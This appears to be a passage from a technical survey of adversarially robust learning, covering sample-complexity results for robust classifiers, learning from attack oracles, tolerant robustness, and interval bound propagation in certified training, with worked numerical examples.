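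For the result to carry over to new inputs, Feige and colleagues require about $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ examples, where N is the number of available classifiers and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 184,000 examples. This bound is useless for an infinite family of classifiers. In ordinary learning, if such a family has finite VC dimension, any classifier from it that fits enough training data also does well on new data.

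*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this can fail completely under attack. In a small version of its construction, there are 30 inputs, all labelled +1, with threat sets that don't overlap. For each group of ten inputs, the family has one classifier that is wrong at a single altered version of each input in the group and right everywhere else. No two classifiers are wrong at the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

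Suppose the data come evenly from 20 of the 30 inputs. Only the classifier whose weak points lie around the other ten is robust on all the data. A learner who has seen ten examples can avoid classifiers that are fragile on those. But any classifier it picks is still fragile on ten inputs it has not seen, and it cannot tell which of these belong to the data. On average, the chosen classifier fails under attack on at least a quarter of the data. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions of every size into a family of VC dimension 1 for which no number of training examples is enough.

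The difficulty disappears if the learner may return a classifier outside the family. A majority vote of any three of these classifiers is right everywhere, since no point fools two of them. Montasser and colleagues prove that this approach works in general. Their learner fits classifiers robustly to small subsets of the training data and combines them in a vote. The vote depends on only a few of the training examples, so the rest act as a test set.

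The number of examples is about $vv^*/\varepsilon$, where v is the VC dimension and v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. The two dimensions are about equal for linear classifiers, but in the worst case v* is exponential in v and can be as large as 2,047 when v = 10.

### Learning from the attack alone

That learner needs a routine that fits small data sets with no errors under any allowed attack, so it still relies on an exact attack. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) replaces the routine with any ordinary learner. The method lists all k alterations of every training input, then repeatedly runs the learner on samples from this list, giving more weight to the points it has got wrong. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on k,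 and the number of training runs grows only like $(\ln n+\ln k)^2$.

For CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, ln k is about 8,700, which would mean about 76 million runs, ignoring constant factors. For some threat sets and families, every such method provably needs at least $\ln k/\ln(2/\varepsilon)$ runs, which is about 2,900 for the same ln k and ε = 0.1. Before the first run, the program would also have to write out a list of more than $10^{3700}$ entries per image.

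In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), the learner isn't given the threat set. It can only submit a classifier and a labelled input to a perfect attack, which returns an alteration that causes an error or confirms that none exists. The simplest algorithm resembles adversarial training. It attacks each training input in turn, updates the classifier after every successful attack, and repeats until a full pass finds no errors.

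This ends only if the learner can keep its number of mistakes below a fixed limit on any sequence of inputs that some classifier in the family labels correctly. The smallest such limit, L, is the family's Littlestone dimension. Suppose each classifier outputs +1 above a cutoff, with 1,024 possible cutoffs. A learner that always tries the middle remaining cutoff halves the possibilities with each mistake, so L = 10. At most ten attacks succeed, and the algorithm finishes within eleven passes. The theorem requires about (L + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 260, so eleven passes make at most 2,860 calls to the attack.

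If the cutoff can be any real number, L is infinite, because the halving can go on forever. Montasser and colleagues prove that a perfect attack is enough to learn a family robustly exactly when L is finite. A more complicated algorithm uses a number of examples that doesn't depend on L, but it makes many more calls to the attack. The table gives the main terms in the numbers of examples and calls when some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors in the number of examples, and the probability of failure.

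| What the learner can use | Examples | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Exact robust fitting of small data sets | $vv^*/\varepsilon$ | Not counted |
| A list of k alterations per input and any ordinary learner | $vv^{*2}/\varepsilon$ | $(\ln n+\ln k)^2$ training runs |
| A perfect attack, simple algorithm | $L/\varepsilon$ | L attacks per example |
| A perfect attack, fewer examples | $vv^{*2}/\varepsilon$ | L times an exponential in $v^2v^{*2}$ |

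When no classifier in the family is perfectly robust, a simple method based on weighted votes guarantees only that adversarial risk is at most about twice the lowest in the family. If the best classifier fails on 10% of inputs, the bound is just over 20%.

For imperfect attacks such as PGD, Montasser and colleagues can still guarantee a low error rate, with a number of examples that grows with L. The guarantee holds only against future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker doesn't adapt. An attack that never changes its input satisfies this condition, but the guarantee then covers only unaltered data.

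A defender who can keep updating the classifier after release gets a stronger guarantee. If the defender learns the true label after each successful attack, and some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, then at most L attacks will ever succeed, regardless of who the attacker is or how its methods change. With the 1,024 cutoffs, the limit is ten. This guarantee suits a spam filter, which can tolerate a few failures, better than a system where one failure is a disaster.

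### Protection against a slightly smaller threat set

These requirements fall sharply if the learner is compared with classifiers facing a slightly stronger attack. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022), the attacker can move an input by up to r, but the learner only has to match the lowest risk that any classifier in the family has when the attacker can move inputs by up to (1 + γ)r. With r = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the learner is compared with the best classifier at 10/255. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) applies the same definition to any two threat sets where one contains the other.

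The extra margin makes random search useful. Ashtiani and colleagues' first algorithm moves the training inputs at random, trains an ordinary classifier on them, and answers each query with a majority vote over nearby points. An isolated misclassified point can't change this vote. To fool it, an attacker needs a small ball in which about half the points are misclassified, and random alterations eventually land in such a ball.

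In high dimensions it tends to be later. A ball of radius γr fills $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^d$ of the larger threat set, which is about one part in 26 billion for γ = 0.1 and d = 10, so the number of examples grows like $v(1+1/\gamma)^{O(d)}/\varepsilon$. This algorithm also needs some classifier in the family to make no errors at the larger distance.

Their second algorithm drops that requirement and needs only about $dv\ln(1+1/\gamma)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is about 24v/ε² when γ = 0.1 and d = 10. It does this by combining random alterations and votes with the compression idea from the 2019 paper. Without tolerance, they knew of no bound polynomial in the VC dimension. Robi Bhattacharjee and colleagues later showed that, for many families, a small change to ordinary robust fitting is enough to learn from a number of examples polynomial in both v and d. Awasthi and colleagues also give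 up part of the radius for quadratic classifiers, but to save computing time.

### Bounding the worst loss from above

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it doesn't need an attack that reliably finds the worst case. Any error in the bound overstates the loss. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values at each neuron, is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

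If a layer's inputs have centres μ and can each vary by up to r in either direction, then a layer with weights W and constants b has outputs with

$$\text{centre } W\mu+b,\qquad \text{radius } |W|\,r ,$$

where |W| contains the absolute weights. For a single linear score this is the exact formula from the beginning, with a radius of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. A ReLU never decreases, so the program just applies it to both ends of the range.

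Take the input (0.6, 0.4) with label +1, ε = 0.1, and a network that computes

$$u_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad u_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad \text{score}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2)-0.5 .$$

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range from interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| u₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

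The network is robust here, because the score never falls below 0.1, but the interval bound of −0.1 can't prove it. The score could reach −0.1 only if u₁ were at its lowest and u₂ at its highest, which would require x₁ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that the interval method ignores such dependencies and that the resulting excess in the bounds grows from layer to layer. With ε = 0.05, the lower bound on the score rises to 0.1, which proves that the network is robust at that budget.

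During training, the program puts the lower bound into the loss. In the example at ε = 0.1, this gives a logistic loss of 0.74, while the true worst loss is 0.64. The computed loss is never below the true worst loss, so lowering it limits both, but it also pushes the network toward weights that make the intervals tight, which can reduce accuracy. With more than two labels, the program bounds the true label's score minus each of the others, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes. If all the lower bounds are positive, no allowed alteration causes an error.

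*Position* (2025) notes that convex relaxations, which bound the outputs with sloping lines instead of boxes, usually give tighter bounds than intervals, but intervals apply to more kinds of network. Until recently, both were limited to a narrow range of architectures. A defender can also train with one bound and check the finished network with a slower, more exact verifier.

A certificate also bounds how far an attack falls short of the worst case. In the example, an attack that brings the score down to 0.15 can be at most 0.25 short of the worst, because the certificate rules out any score below −0.1. Similarly, for the digit network trained to be easy to verify, the verifier's guarantee implies that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.

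On colour photographs, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are much further apart. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a weighted mix of the loss under attack and the interval bound. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a verifier could guarantee about 35% accuracy, and accuracy on unaltered images was about 53%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the public RobustBench ranking has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The 35% holds against every attack within the budget, including ones not yet invented, while a better attack could still lower the 75.28%.
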